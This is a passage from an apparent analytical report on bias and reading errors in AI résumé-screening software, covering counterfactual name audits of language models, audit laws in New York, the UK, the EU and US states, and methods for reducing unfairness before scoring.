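Counterfactual tests avoid many of these problems because the auditor decides which name goes on each résumé. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan created four pairs of profiles for each of 6,006 real entry-level vacancies, or 24,024 pairs in total. The profiles in each pair differed only in the name, which was typical of Black Americans in one and White Americans in the other. The researchers asked 14 models whether to invite each candidate to a phone interview.

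Nine models significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured White names by 2.12 points, and the other four models showed no significant gap. All these differences are small by the standard of the four-fifths rule. GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted 91% of the profiles, so its gap amounts to an impact ratio of about 0.98. Even a difference of this size is statistically significant because there were so many pairs.

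An average gap near zero can also hide a large effect on individuals. GPT-oss-120b's gap was 0.16 percentage points, yet it accepted one candidate and rejected the other in 2,803 pairs, or 11.7%. It chose the candidate with the White name in 1,382 of those pairs and the one with the Black name in 1,421, so the differences almost cancelled out. Because the model accepted about 13% of profiles, roughly 45% of its acceptances went to someone whose otherwise identical counterpart it rejected. Gao and colleagues did not compare pairs with two White names or repeat the same profile, so it is unclear whether race, the particular names or random variation caused the split decisions.

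In *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching*, Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models with real résumés and job descriptions from 40 occupations. They changed names and schools to make 80 versions of each résumé, and each model rated every version from 1 to 10. They found no clear effect of race or sex on the ratings from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4o. Llama 1's ratings varied with race in about 80% of occupations, but they barely distinguished suitable résumés from unsuitable ones, so the model was unfit for hiring regardless of bias.

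| Study | Résumés | What differed | What the model decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Invented profiles | Names typical of Black and White Americans, or of men and women | Yes or no to a phone interview |
| Iso and colleagues | Real résumés, edited | Names from eight countries and four kinds of school | A score from 1 to 10 |
| Vaishampayan and colleagues | Real résumés, unchanged | Everything that differed between the applicants | Scores from 1 to 5 on four criteria |

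The results for GPT-3.5 Turbo are the easiest to compare. Gao and colleagues found a gap in favour of White names, while Iso and colleagues found no clear gap. Part of this difference may be statistical. Iso and colleagues used L1 regression, which penalises every estimated effect and sets small ones to exactly zero. A zero in their results therefore means only that any effect was too small to survive the penalty. A yes-or-no decision can also reveal a slight preference that disappears when a model rounds its rating to a whole number.

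The names differed as well. Judging by the published list, Iso and colleagues used Zulu and Twi names for Black candidates, which a model may associate with South Africa and Ghana rather than with Black Americans. The list also mistakenly puts Juana and Blanca among the Mexican men and Rodrigo among the Mexican women. Such errors would weaken any measured effect of sex.

Finally, the studies gave their models different information about the job. Gao and colleagues provided the employer, job title, location and posting date, but not the duties or required skills. Iso and colleagues provided the whole job description. A name may affect a model's output more when the model has little other information.

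Iso and colleagues concluded that a candidate's school affected scores more often than their name. In Llama 3.1 70B, education affected scores in 40% of occupations, up from 20% in the previous version. These percentages show how often an effect survived the penalty, but not how large it was. On average, the model rated graduates of women's colleges at most 0.03 points lower than Ivy League graduates, although opposite effects in different occupations may have cancelled out. This comparison also combines the effects of sex and prestige. Comparing women's colleges with equally prestigious coeducational ones would separate them.

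Vaishampayan and colleagues asked a different question because their applicants differed in much more than their names. They measured gaps between groups with Cohen's d, the difference in averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. For work experience, the gap between Asian and White applicants was 0.33 in GPT-4's ratings and 0.77 in the students'. For certificates, the gap between men and women was 0.38 in GPT-4's ratings but only 0.03 in the students'. All 40 published gaps are positive, so they seem to show only the size of each gap, not which group scored higher.

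These figures do not show that GPT-4 was less biased than the students about race or more biased about sex, since some groups may have had more relevant experience or more certificates. The sex gap could also come from different scoring standards. When a job required no certificates, GPT-4 gave a 1 where the students gave a 3, so if women applied for such jobs more often, GPT-4 would have given them a lower average even if their sex had no effect on its scores.

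### Does the software choose the better candidate?

An audit should check whether the software picks the better candidate as well as whether selection rates are equal, because software that chose at random would also have equal rates. Castleman and colleagues did this with their pairs of résumés.

The models did worse when the candidates' qualifications were closer. When the better candidate had three extra qualifications, GPT-5 chose her 98% to 99% of the time, depending on which model had written the résumés. When she had only one, GPT-5 chose her 83% to 90% of the time, and Llama 3.3 70B only 44% to 50%. Most errors were ties rather than choices of the weaker candidate. A tie does little harm if a recruiter then reads both résumés, but the better candidate loses her advantage if the software breaks ties at random.

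With anonymised real résumés from an online forum instead of invented ones, Claude Sonnet 4's success rate for software engineers fell from 97% to 92%, GPT-5's from 94% to 87% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 72% to 43%. This suggests that audits using neat, invented résumés can make software look more accurate than it is in use.

When the models had to choose between equally qualified candidates, they chose White men least often overall. GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups, while Claude Sonnet 4 showed larger gaps. The pattern weakened or reversed for a sales job that required German. Castleman and colleagues suggest that training meant to reduce bias may have overcorrected. The test design may also have contributed, because some résumés signalled race or sex with an award from a professional association for the candidate's group. If the same wording was used for White men, a model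 may have reacted to how unusual such an association would be.

### When the format of the test creates the gap

Chen and Xiao examined how much such results depend on how the question is asked. For *Beyond the Name*, published in September 2026, they wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and made 31 versions of each. The versions differed only in a section on community work, activities and interests, which either suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background, with varying clarity, or gave no clue to the candidate's background.

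The models identified the background correctly 75.7% of the time on average, but their success depended on how obvious the clues were. They were always right when the clues were explicit. With the faintest clues, their success rates ranged from 8.6% to 69.0%. An auditor who used only explicit clues would have concluded that all the models were equally good at identifying the background.

Nine models then compared pairs of résumés. When they had to pick a winner, they selected candidates from a minority background at 0.39 times the rate of Anglo candidates, far below the four-fifths threshold. Seven of the nine declared a tie in at least 94% of pairs when allowed to, and the apparent disadvantage disappeared.

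A calculation shows how the rules can have this effect. In a forced choice between two people, a ratio of 0.39 corresponds to about 28 wins and 72 losses in 100 comparisons. If the model instead declares 96 ties and splits the other four in the same proportion, and each tie counts as half a win for each side, the totals are 49.1 and 50.9, and the ratio is 0.97.

Chen and Xiao consider the 0.39 ratio spurious, partly because models that had to choose usually picked whichever candidate came first. But if each résumé came first equally often, this tendency would affect both groups equally and could not produce the ratio by itself. The forced choice may have magnified a slight preference for something in the Anglo text. That would matter to an employer whose software ranks people through forced comparisons, so the ratio is misleading only for software that works differently.

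When the models scored each résumé separately, the common difference between minority and Anglo versions was less than 0.13 points out of 100. If 300 applicants' scores are spread evenly over 50 points, as in the earlier example of a recruiter who opens 25 résumés, 0.13 points amounts to less than one place in the ranking. Most models also shortlisted every candidate, so their shortlists could not have revealed a preference. All the candidates met the mandatory requirements, and a stricter cut-off might have separated them.

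Random variation can look like bias too. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (November 2026), Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues scored the same 572 résumés seven times for 11 jobs. On average, 30% of the candidates in GPT-6 Luna's usual top five were missing from the top five in any one run. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the figure was 18%. Ties at the cut-off explain part of this variation.

When a name or a line about sex, ethnicity or origin was added, 24.5% to 50.0% of GPT-6 Luna's original top five dropped out, compared with 3.7% to 14.8% of GPT-6.1 Sol's. An auditor who ran each version only once might have blamed the added details for changes that would have happened without them.

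Variation between runs can also hide a real effect. Neither GPT model showed a statistically significant difference between groups. JEV, a model that returns probabilities for fixed answers instead of writing text, hardly varied between runs, so the researchers could detect very small differences in its scores. Candidates with Black names scored 0.24 points out of 100 higher than those with White names, and candidates with Asian names scored 0.11 points lower. The GPT models may have had preferences this small, but detecting them would take many more runs.

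### Why a name test misses a misread title

Suppose an auditor submits Keller's résumé twice, once under her own name and once under a man's. The parser files "AP & Ledger Coordinator" under logistics both times, so each copy drops 35 places and the auditor finds no difference. The error could still put women behind. If 30% of the women and 10% of the men who apply have titles like hers, the error lowers women by an average of 10.5 places and men by 3.5.

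A name test on the original files can catch some reading errors, such as when an unfamiliar name confuses the parser. Gao and colleagues could not have found any reading errors, because they gave the models ready-made fields for education and past jobs instead of résumés that a parser had to read.

Changing more attributes helps only if the auditor knows which ones to change. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) proposes a tool that sets sex, race and related features to the values of the advantaged group, rescores the candidate and flags any decision that changes. Barach acknowledges that the tool misses any proxy the auditor has not listed. An auditor who listed sex but not netball would miss the penalty on netball players.

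The tool distinguished biased decisions from others very well on census data, scoring 0.963 where 0.5 is chance. But Barach defined a biased decision as one that changes when the tool resets the listed features. The score therefore shows that the tool's results match this definition, not that it finds every kind of bias. Barach tested the tool on data about income and criminal reoffending, not on résumés.

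To find Keller's problem, the auditor has to change the job title while keeping the name and duties the same. One version of the résumé would read "AP & Ledger Coordinator" and the other "Accounts payable clerk". The auditor would compare the occupation the software records for each version to find the misreading, then compare their ranks to see how many places Keller loses. To measure the gap between women and men, the auditor would also have to count how often each group uses such titles on real résumés. With the figures above, that gap is 35 × (0.30 − 0.10), or seven places. If both groups used these titles equally often, the gap would be zero, but Keller would still lose her 35 places.

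## What do audit laws require, and what have official checks found?

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-known law that makes employers audit hiring software. It requires only an audit of the software's outcomes, so an employer can comply without anyone checking whether the software reads candidates' job titles correctly. The EU's AI Act will also require checks on data and accuracy, starting in December 2027.

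### Which tools New York covers

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since July 5, 2023. Employers may use an "automated employment decision tool" only if it has had an independent bias audit within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) defines what counts as such a tool. A computer must have at least partly chosen the inputs and their weights. A filter that a recruiter sets up for the exact phrase "account reconciliation" needs no audit, even though it rejects Keller for her wording.

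The tool must also produce something like a score, a ranking or a tag. Assigning a skill to a candidate counts, but converting a résumé from PDF to text does not. If a parser jumbles Keller's two-column page, the rule doesn't cover the step where the mistake happens, although the mistake may still affect a ranking that the auditor examines.

Finally, the law applies only if the employer relies heavily on the score, meaning that the score is the only criterion, outweighs every other criterion or can override a person's conclusion. An employer that gives the score and a recruiter's opinion equal weight can conclude that it needs no audit, and outsiders cannot easily check.

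### What the auditor calculates and the employer publishes

The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Black women. If the tool selects people or sorts them into classes, the ratios compare selection rates. If it gives scores, the ratios compare "scoring rates", the share of each group that scores above the median.

An impact ratio based on the median score can miss differences in whose résumés get read. Suppose 150 men and 150 women apply, and 75 of each score above the median. The impact ratio for scoring above the median is 1. But if the recruiter opens only the first 25 résumés, and 20 of them belong to men, the impact ratio for being read is 0.25.

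The auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, so an audit of 10,000 applicants could omit a group of nearly 200 people. Several employers can also pool their data, and a gap between groups at one employer may not show in the combined figures. DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), rules out guessing applicants' sex or race from other information.

The auditor must not have helped to develop, sell or use the tool, and must have no financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The published summary gives the audit date, the data source, the number of applicants, the rates, the ratios and the number of people the auditor could not assign to a category.

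Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking that law, though the figure might help applicants who sue for discrimination.

### Reading errors that the ratio hides

As the earlier example of equal error rates showed, a parser can reject more than half of the qualified applicants and still have an impact ratio of 1. The ratio can also be 1 when the parser reads one group's résumés much less accurately, if a larger share of that group is qualified.

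| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Qualified applicants | 200 | 250 |
| Share of qualified applicants the software recognises | 90% | 72% |
| Applicants who pass | 180 | 180 |
| Qualified applicants rejected | 20 | 70 |

In this hypothetical case, the software rejects 70 qualified women and 20 qualified men, but both groups have a selection rate of 36%. An auditor would have to compare the extracted skills with the résumés to find the problem.

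The city does not require audits to cover age or disability. A tool could rank applicants over 40 far below younger ones, and the published figures would not show it. The largest claim against Workday concerns age, so an audit that met only the city's minimum requirements would not help settle it.

### How well New York enforces the law

In December 2025 the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of DCWP's work between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and checked compliance.

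RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while DCWP had found one. These figures are better evidence about DCWP's checks than about employers in general, since 32 companies are a small sample and one company could account for several instances.

DCWP had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to the comptroller's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. Complaints are unlikely to reveal these employers, because applicants often don't know that software screened them. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that DCWP has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations.

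A larger study, *Null Compliance* (2024), also found few published audits. Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The researchers could not tell whether the other employers had broken the law, used no such software or decided that their software fell outside the law's definition. The published ratios may be better than average, because an employer with a bad result has more reason to decide that the law does not apply.

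### What the UK regulator found inside the vendors

Between August 2023 and May 2024, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, audited companies that develop or supply hiring tools, with their consent. Its staff interviewed the companies' employees and examined design documents. Some of the tools scored skills from résumés, but the audits did not cover generative AI, so they provide little evidence about language models that read whole résumés.

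The ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) reports that most providers tested their tools' accuracy before launch, using measures such as precision and recall, and repeated the tests later. But they generally set their own targets, and some accepted inputs that were only slightly correlated with the expected results.

One provider had not formally tested its tool's accuracy before launch and relied on the tool being "at least better than random". That is a very low standard. If half of the applicants can do the job, a tool that judges 55% of them correctly is better than random but wrong about 45 in every 100.

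The ICO did not condemn this provider outright, because its tool gave only indicative grades in limited areas and recruiters could correct them. The tool learned from these corrections, which may have made it more accurate, but if recruiters marked one group down unfairly, it could also have learned to do the same. The ICO wrote that better-than-random accuracy would usually not be enough for a tool that makes decisions without human involvement.

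Many providers checked for bias with the four-fifths rule. When they found a gap, they typically removed the inputs that seemed to cause it or gave them less weight. Several inferred applicants' sex or ethnicity, often from their names, instead of asking for it. They could infer ethnicity only in broad categories such as "white", "black" and "Asian", and generally could not show that their inferences were reliable enough.

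Wrong guesses can make a gap look smaller, as in the earlier example of mislabelled applicants. The ICO concluded that inferred data would not be accurate enough to monitor bias and so would not comply with data protection law. Providers had often inferred the data without a lawful basis or the applicants' knowledge. Some tools let recruiters filter out people with certain protected characteristics.

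The ICO praised a maker of assessment games that asked candidates for demographic details in an optional survey. It also praised a provider that collected no more than ten years of work history. This limit removes some clues to age, but it could also remove relevant experience. If Keller had spent the past decade in another field, the software would have no record of her work in accounts payable.

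The auditors made 296 recommendations. Companies accepted 97% of them and partly accepted the rest. The ICO later checked on some of the companies with the most serious problems and confirmed that they had started work on the changes. But it did not publish the tools' accuracy scores, so employers cannot use the report to compare products.

The ICO then spoke to more than 30 employers, who took part voluntarily, for *Recruitment rewired* (March 2026). It found that many were probably letting software make decisions without meaningful human involvement, and that they lacked some of the safeguards the law requires for such decisions. According to DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026), many did not acknowledge that they were making automated decisions.

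This was not an audit. According to the ICO's *Key findings*, it did not examine outcomes for applicants, so it provides no evidence on whether the software misread résumés or disadvantaged a group.

### What the EU will require from December 2027

Under the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates counts as high-risk. The duties for such systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them to December 2, 2027, partly because the technical standards were late.

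Three of these duties bear directly on reading errors:

- **Data:** The data for training and testing must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Providers must look for biases that could lead to discrimination and take steps to reduce them. A test limited to titles that exactly match a list, like the one at InfoJobs, might not count as representative.
- **Accuracy:** A system must be accurate enough for its purpose, and its instructions must state how accurate it is and by what measure. The Act sets no minimum score. Providers must report accuracy for particular groups only "when appropriate".
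- **Human oversight:** Providers must design the system so that people can understand its limits and override it. Employers must give this task to someone with the necessary training and authority.

The choice of accuracy measure could matter a great deal, as it did at InfoJobs, where the main published measure did not show most of the gap between men and women. Oversight also depends on what the recruiter can see. A recruiter who sees only a ranked list cannot tell that the software classified Keller under logistics, and if they open only the top 25 résumés, they will not review hers, which ranked 53rd, and so will have no reason to overrule its ranking.

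A parser sold by itself might be exempt from these duties. The Act exempts some systems that perform a "narrow procedural task", such as, according to its recitals, turning unstructured data into structured data. The exemption does not apply to a system that profiles people, such as one that evaluates how well they would do a job. A vendor could argue that a parser that only fills in fields does no profiling, but the vendor would have to document this assessment before selling the parser. The vendor of a product that both parses and ranks résumés would have a much weaker case.

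Systems on the market before December 2, 2027 are also exempt from the duties until their design changes significantly. The vendor can keep selling new copies of the same model in the meantime. Hiring software changes often, but it is unclear whether retraining a title classifier or installing a new release of ESCO would count as a significant change. Providers and employers have until August 2, 2030 to make systems intended for public authorities comply, whether or not the design has changed.

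### When may a European company use sensitive data to look for bias?

EU data protection law gives special protection to data on ethnicity, health and some other traits, but not to data on sex or age. This helps explain why InfoJobs could compare men with women but not migrants with other applicants. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act added Article 4a, which allows companies in exceptional cases to use specially protected data to detect and correct bias. It replaced a narrower provision for providers of high-risk systems and also covers employers that use those systems. It has applied since July 27, 2026, well before the other duties, so that providers can prepare.

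The company must show that the use is strictly necessary and that other data, including invented or anonymised data, would not be enough. A vendor that only wants to know whether names affect scores would struggle to meet this condition, because it can test that with invented résumés. A vendor measuring whether its parser misses more skills on résumés from one ethnic group would have a better argument, because invented résumés cannot show how real applicants write.

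Other conditions could make such audits difficult. The company must restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties, and delete it once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. An outside auditor may therefore be unable to receive the data, even though independence is central to New York's law. To check a year later whether the bias has returned, the company may have to collect the data again. Article 4a permits employers to use the data but does not require them to look for bias.

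### State laws and federal policy in the United States

Connecticut requires notices instead of audits. *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026) requires employers, from October 1, 2027, to notify applicants before software plays a substantial part in a hiring decision. The notice must name the product, list the categories and sources of personal data, and explain how the software will assess the data. Keller would learn that the software evaluates her job titles, but not that it had recorded the wrong one. Companies may withhold trade secrets if they say so and explain why. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these rules.

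Since October 1, 2026, Connecticut employers also cannot use blaming the software as a defense against a discrimination complaint. A court may consider whether the employer tested it for bias, how good and how recent the tests were, and what the employer did about the results. The law does not require any test, but it gives employers a reason to do more than calculate a single impact ratio.

California's Civil Rights Council took a similar approach in regulations that took effect on October 1, 2025. They apply the state's existing discrimination law to automated hiring systems and make evidence of bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant in a dispute. Employers must also keep these systems' input and output data for four years. This could preserve the occupation and skills that the software recorded for an applicant who later sues. In Illinois, employers have had to tell people about certain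 uses of AI since January 1, 2026, and may not use it in ways that discriminate, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

By contrast, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 in April 2025, which directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act still allows disparate impact claims over race and sex, so applicants can continue to sue. But a federal agency is less likely to investigate the software for them, and they may have to obtain the data and pay for the statistical analysis themselves.

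## Can unfairness be reduced before candidates are scored?

Before software scores anyone, a vendor can fix the taxonomy, the candidate's record, the text that goes into the model or the model itself. Each fix addresses a different fault. Adding "AP & Ledger Coordinator" to a list of titles would help Dana Keller, but it would not stop a model from penalising candidates for mentioning netball. If the vendor deleted her name, the software would still classify her job under logistics.

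### Adding titles and occupations

The easiest fix is to add missing synonyms. The European Commission's *Note on ESCO developments* (2023) describes how ESCO's terms were compared with the wording of online vacancies. An algorithm ranked possible additions by how close they were in meaning and how often they appeared, and the English version gained about 50 synonyms, which is few for some 3,000 occupations. The words also came from employers, and a title like Keller's may never appear in an advert. A vendor could search its stored résumés instead, but if it also ranked titles by frequency, those that only a small group uses would come last.

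Gendered titles are easier to cover because there are fewer forms to add. The European Commission allows each ESCO occupation one standard term for a man and one for a woman, plus any number of alternatives. "Air hostess" and "steward" both lead to "flight attendant". Hidden terms can cover other forms, such as the German for a female Roman Catholic priest. A vendor has to load all these terms, since the preferred term is often a combined form such as "waiter/waitress", which few people write on a résumé. The vendor could also add newer forms, such as "abogade". Adding terms helps only when the software looks titles up.

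Adding whole occupations could matter more if a list divides men's work more finely than women's. *Paper on gender bias in the EurOccupations database*, by de Ruijter, de Ruijter and Jacobs (2009), counted 481 male-dominated occupations, 200 female-dominated ones and 818 mixed ones on a European list. Such a list may give a specialised metalworker his own code but put a specialised carer under the same code as every other carer. The count is rough because the researchers had figures on sex for only ten broad groups and gave every occupation in a group the same label. Finer categories also give a classifier more similar titles to confuse.

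Adding entries to a skills taxonomy also does not settle what counts as a skill. Junor and Hampson (2024) argue that a taxonomy without an agreed definition of skill will probably describe some work in more detail than other work and leave some skills unrecognised.

### Leaving a title unassigned

A classifier that is unsure about a job title can leave the occupation blank. *STEP* (2026), which recommends career paths, first gives a classifier the job title and description and accepts the top answer if its confidence is above 0.45. Otherwise, the classifier tries again with a standardised title written by a language model, and its answer is accepted only if its confidence is above 0.85. If both attempts fail, the occupation is "unknown".

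If the classifier puts Keller's job under logistics with a confidence of 0.40, the system discards that answer and tries again. The second attempt may find "accounts payable clerk". If it doesn't, her occupation is recorded as "unknown" instead of logistics. But a filter that requires an accounting occupation will still reject her if it treats "unknown" as "no", so someone has to read the résumés marked "unknown" or ask the applicants.

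A threshold can't catch errors that the classifier makes confidently, and it may protect one group better than another. The threshold at InfoJobs, for example, protected men better than women.

### Letting candidates correct their records

Keller could fix the error in seconds if the application form showed her the occupation the software had recorded. The form could also prevent the error by suggesting standard titles as she types, and the European Commission's *Implementation of ESCO* lists autocomplete as one use. A chatbot can also ask about skills that people forget to mention. Tabiya is developing one called Compass, which helps jobseekers record skills from paid and unpaid work, according to the Global Development Incubator.

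Forster and colleagues propose a framework in which missing information, contradictions or serious extraction errors would stop a profile from going forward until someone had resolved them. The system would log recurring differences in how well the software extracts different groups' skills and take them into account when it ranks people, without holding profiles back. This seems the wrong way round for group fairness, because a pattern of small omissions can deprive a group of more places than a few glaring errors, and a later adjustment to the ranking can't restore the missing skills.

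Letting applicants correct their skills can also widen the gap between groups. In the earlier example with three required skills, recall was 0.90 in group A and 0.75 in group B, and the impact ratio was 0.58. If applicants in both groups restored four-fifths of their missing skills, the ratio would rise to 0.91. If group A restored all of them and group B only a fifth, the number of qualified people who pass would rise from 146 to 200 in group A and from 84 to 102 in group B. The ratio would fall to 0.51, even though more people from both groups would pass. A vendor therefore needs to check who uses the correction page. It also needs to check whether people add skills they don't have.

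### Neutralising titles and removing names

Software can convert masculine and feminine titles into one form before comparing them, which addresses the instability that García-Sardiña and colleagues found in all five of their models. Translating everything into English also gives most titles a single form, but it can lose distinctions between occupations, and the TalentCLEF team that tried it had the lowest accuracy. A rule that changes only the endings loses fewer distinctions. The vendor has to apply it to both vacancies and résumés, or the mismatch between them will remain.

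Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, tested how much such rules hide. They combined 30 anonymous profiles from a German job-matching service with 40 names, 20 male and 20 female. Language models wrote a résumé for each of the 1,200 combinations. The researchers deleted the names, changed "Beraterin" (female consultant) to "Berater", and merged pairs such as "Fachmann" and "Fachfrau" (male and female specialist) into "Fach-mann/-frau". They then trained a simple classifier to guess the sex of the deleted name.

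The classifier correctly identified the candidate's gender for 82.5% of ChatGPT's résumés, 87.7% of Gemini's and 67.0% of Qwen3-8B's, where guessing would give 50%. The strongest clue was "Fachkraft", a neutral word for a specialist, which the models used more often for women. ChatGPT's résumés for men more often contained "Fachmann" or "Fachfrau", and Gemini's contained "Profi". The clean-up preserved part of this clue because it merged "Fachmann" with "Fachfrau" but kept both separate from "Fachkraft". Merging all three would lose almost no information about the work. The classifier could barely distinguish résumés for German names from those for Turkish names, if at all.

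These clues arose because the models had the names when they wrote. The result is therefore only weak evidence about résumés that people write themselves, and Leininger and colleagues did not test whether the clues affected anyone's score. But the result does show that the order of processing matters. If a vendor has a language model summarise each résumé and only then deletes the name, the summary may still contain clues to the applicant's sex. The parser in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) avoids this by masking names, locations and phone numbers before it divides the résumé into fields. The researchers keep applicants' self-reported sex and race separately, so they can still compare groups.

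Masking a candidate's location prevents software from checking whether they live near the job. Tan and colleagues found that languages and hobbies can still be revealing, but deleting languages would remove a skill that some jobs need.

### Training a model to hide sex

It is impossible to list every revealing word, so some developers try to remove the information from the embedding instead. Adversarial debiasing trains three networks together. An encoder turns the résumé into a new list of numbers, a predictor uses this list to estimate how suitable the candidate is, and an adversary uses the same list to guess the candidate's sex. The adversary learns to guess better, while the encoder learns to make the following quantity small:

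(error in the suitability score) − λ × (adversary's error)

The number λ sets how much weight training gives to hiding candidates' sex. Suppose one encoder gives a score error of 0.04 and an adversary's error of 0.20, and another gives 0.05 and 0.65. Training minimizes the score error minus λ times the adversary's error. With λ at 0.1, the totals are 0.02 and −0.015, so training selects the second encoder, which predicts suitability slightly less well but hides sex much better.

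The best-known test on recruitment data is *Closing the Gender Wage Gap* (Rus, Luppes and colleagues, 2022), which used about 900,000 anonymised résumés and 12 million vacancies from the Dutch company DPG. The researchers used a predictor to estimate which of 21 industry groups each jobseeker was interested in. To measure the effect on pay, they matched each of 10,000 résumés to the closest of 23,501 vacancies. They also tried replacing a few gendered words, such as "she" and "man", with neutral ones.

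| Embeddings | Mean hourly pay of recommended jobs, women / men | Gap per year | Recall for industry groups | Predicting sex (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | €25.28 / €26.09 | €1,680 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| Words replaced | €25.19 / €26.14 | €1,900 | 0.38 | 0.93 |
| Adversarial | €27.06 / €27.15 | €180 | 0.21 | 0.82 |

The adversarial method made the average pay gap between men and women statistically insignificant. The gap narrowed in 16 industry groups but widened in the other five, and the difference between men's and women's median pay rose from €0.22 to €0.33 an hour.

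The method also lost a lot of information about people's work. In finance and accounting, Keller's field, recall dropped from 0.47 to 0.29. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 0.90 to 0.89, but a program that always answered "no" would also be right about 89% of the time, because the average jobseeker chose only 2.3 of the 21 groups. Recommending jobs at random would also close the pay gap, and Rus and colleagues had no data on whether the jobs their method recommended suited people.

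Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, later compared adversarial training with deleting gendered text. They used 24,000 invented profiles, each with an unbiased score and one biased by gender. They trained on the biased scores, as an employer with biased records would have to, and counted how many of the 100 candidates with the highest unbiased scores each method put in its top 100. The results are averages over nine embedding models.

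| Biographies | Training | Impact ratio in the top 100 | Best men found | Best women found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 0.28 | 93% | 40% |
| Original | Adversarial | 0.55 | 91% | 61% |
| Gendered text removed | Ordinary | 0.75 | 82% | 66% |
| Gendered text removed | Adversarial | 0.76 | 88% | 69% |

Removing names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from biographies improved the impact ratio more than adversarial training did. Combining the two methods helped find slightly more of the best candidates, but widened the gap between the sexes for some embedding models. A classifier could still predict a person's sex correctly from 75% to 80% of the biographies with those words removed.

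Rus and colleagues found that replacing words made no difference, probably because their résumés were already anonymous and contained few words to replace. Deleting obvious clues therefore seems a sensible first step, but a vendor that has already done so would probably gain little from a longer word list. The invented profiles also contain a simpler bias than real hiring records.

*Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* recommends that vendors also control bias through their choice of ordinary training method, although the audit's significance tests had to leave out some of the models adapted to recruitment.

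### Using the wording of the advert

Adversarial training requires data on each candidate's sex, which an employer may not have. Kumar, Masoudian and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Job Ranking Systems Using Job Advertisement Neutrality*, worked with the adverts instead. Their software ranks jobs for a candidate. They used 2,085 British job adverts in 14 occupations, and 200 online biographies for each occupation in place of résumés. The mix of men and women in each occupation matched the British workforce.

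One method finds biased words by switching the gender in each biography and estimating how much each word in an advert contributes to the change in the advert's score. It keeps about 20 words per occupation, each with a weight for how biased it is. An advert's neutrality is 1 minus the average weight of its biased words, counting repeats. For example, if a word with a weight of 0.6 appears twice and one with a weight of 0.3 appears once, the average is 0.5, so the neutrality is also 0.5. An advert with no more than one biased word has a neutrality of 1.

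Kumar and colleagues measured accuracy with NDCG, which gives more weight to the top of the list and equals 1 when the order is perfect. Their main fairness measure was the gap in NDCG between men and women.

| Method | BERT: accuracy | BERT: gap | DistilRoBERTa: accuracy | DistilRoBERTa: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.812 | 0.117 | 0.779 | 0.138 |
| Balancing men and women in training | 0.798 | 0.126 | 0.734 | 0.145 |
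| Rewarding neutrality in training | 0.744 | 0.124 | 0.670 | 0.127 |
| Re-ordering the top ten by neutrality | 0.870 | 0.065 | 0.843 | 0.087 |

Both changes made before scoring reduced accuracy, and neither narrowed the gap much. Rewarding neutrality lowered accuracy by 0.07 to 0.11 points, while the gap grew slightly for one model and shrank slightly for the other. Two other measures compared each candidate's results with the results for the same biography with the gender switched. Rewarding neutrality made the job lists for the two versions more alike, but for DistilRoBERTa the difference in accuracy between the versions grew from 0.021 to 0.037.

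Changing the final order was the only method that both improved accuracy and narrowed the gap. This is surprising, because an advert's neutrality is the same for every candidate and so carries no information about who would suit the job. The gain may depend on this small set of adverts. The researchers also describe men's and women's results for BERT as indistinguishable after re-ordering, but they used a strict significance threshold of 0.001. The p-value was 0.005, which most researchers would call significant.

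The method can't be reversed to rank applicants for a vacancy. Everyone who applies for Keller's job answers the same advert, so the advert's neutrality can't affect how they rank. An employer could still use the biased words as a guide to rewriting the advert.

### Are skills fairer than titles?

Comparing skills instead of titles would avoid several of these problems. Keller's unusual title and the ending of "administrativa" would matter less. Gasco and colleagues note that skills can also identify suitable people whose earlier job titles seem unrelated to the vacancy. The OECD's *Building a common skills language* supports a broader move towards "skills-first" labour markets. TalentCLEF's most stable system relied partly on profiles of skills and tasks.

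Dropping titles loses information, though. A finance director and a clerk may both list SAP and invoices, and the title is often the clearest sign of who was in charge.

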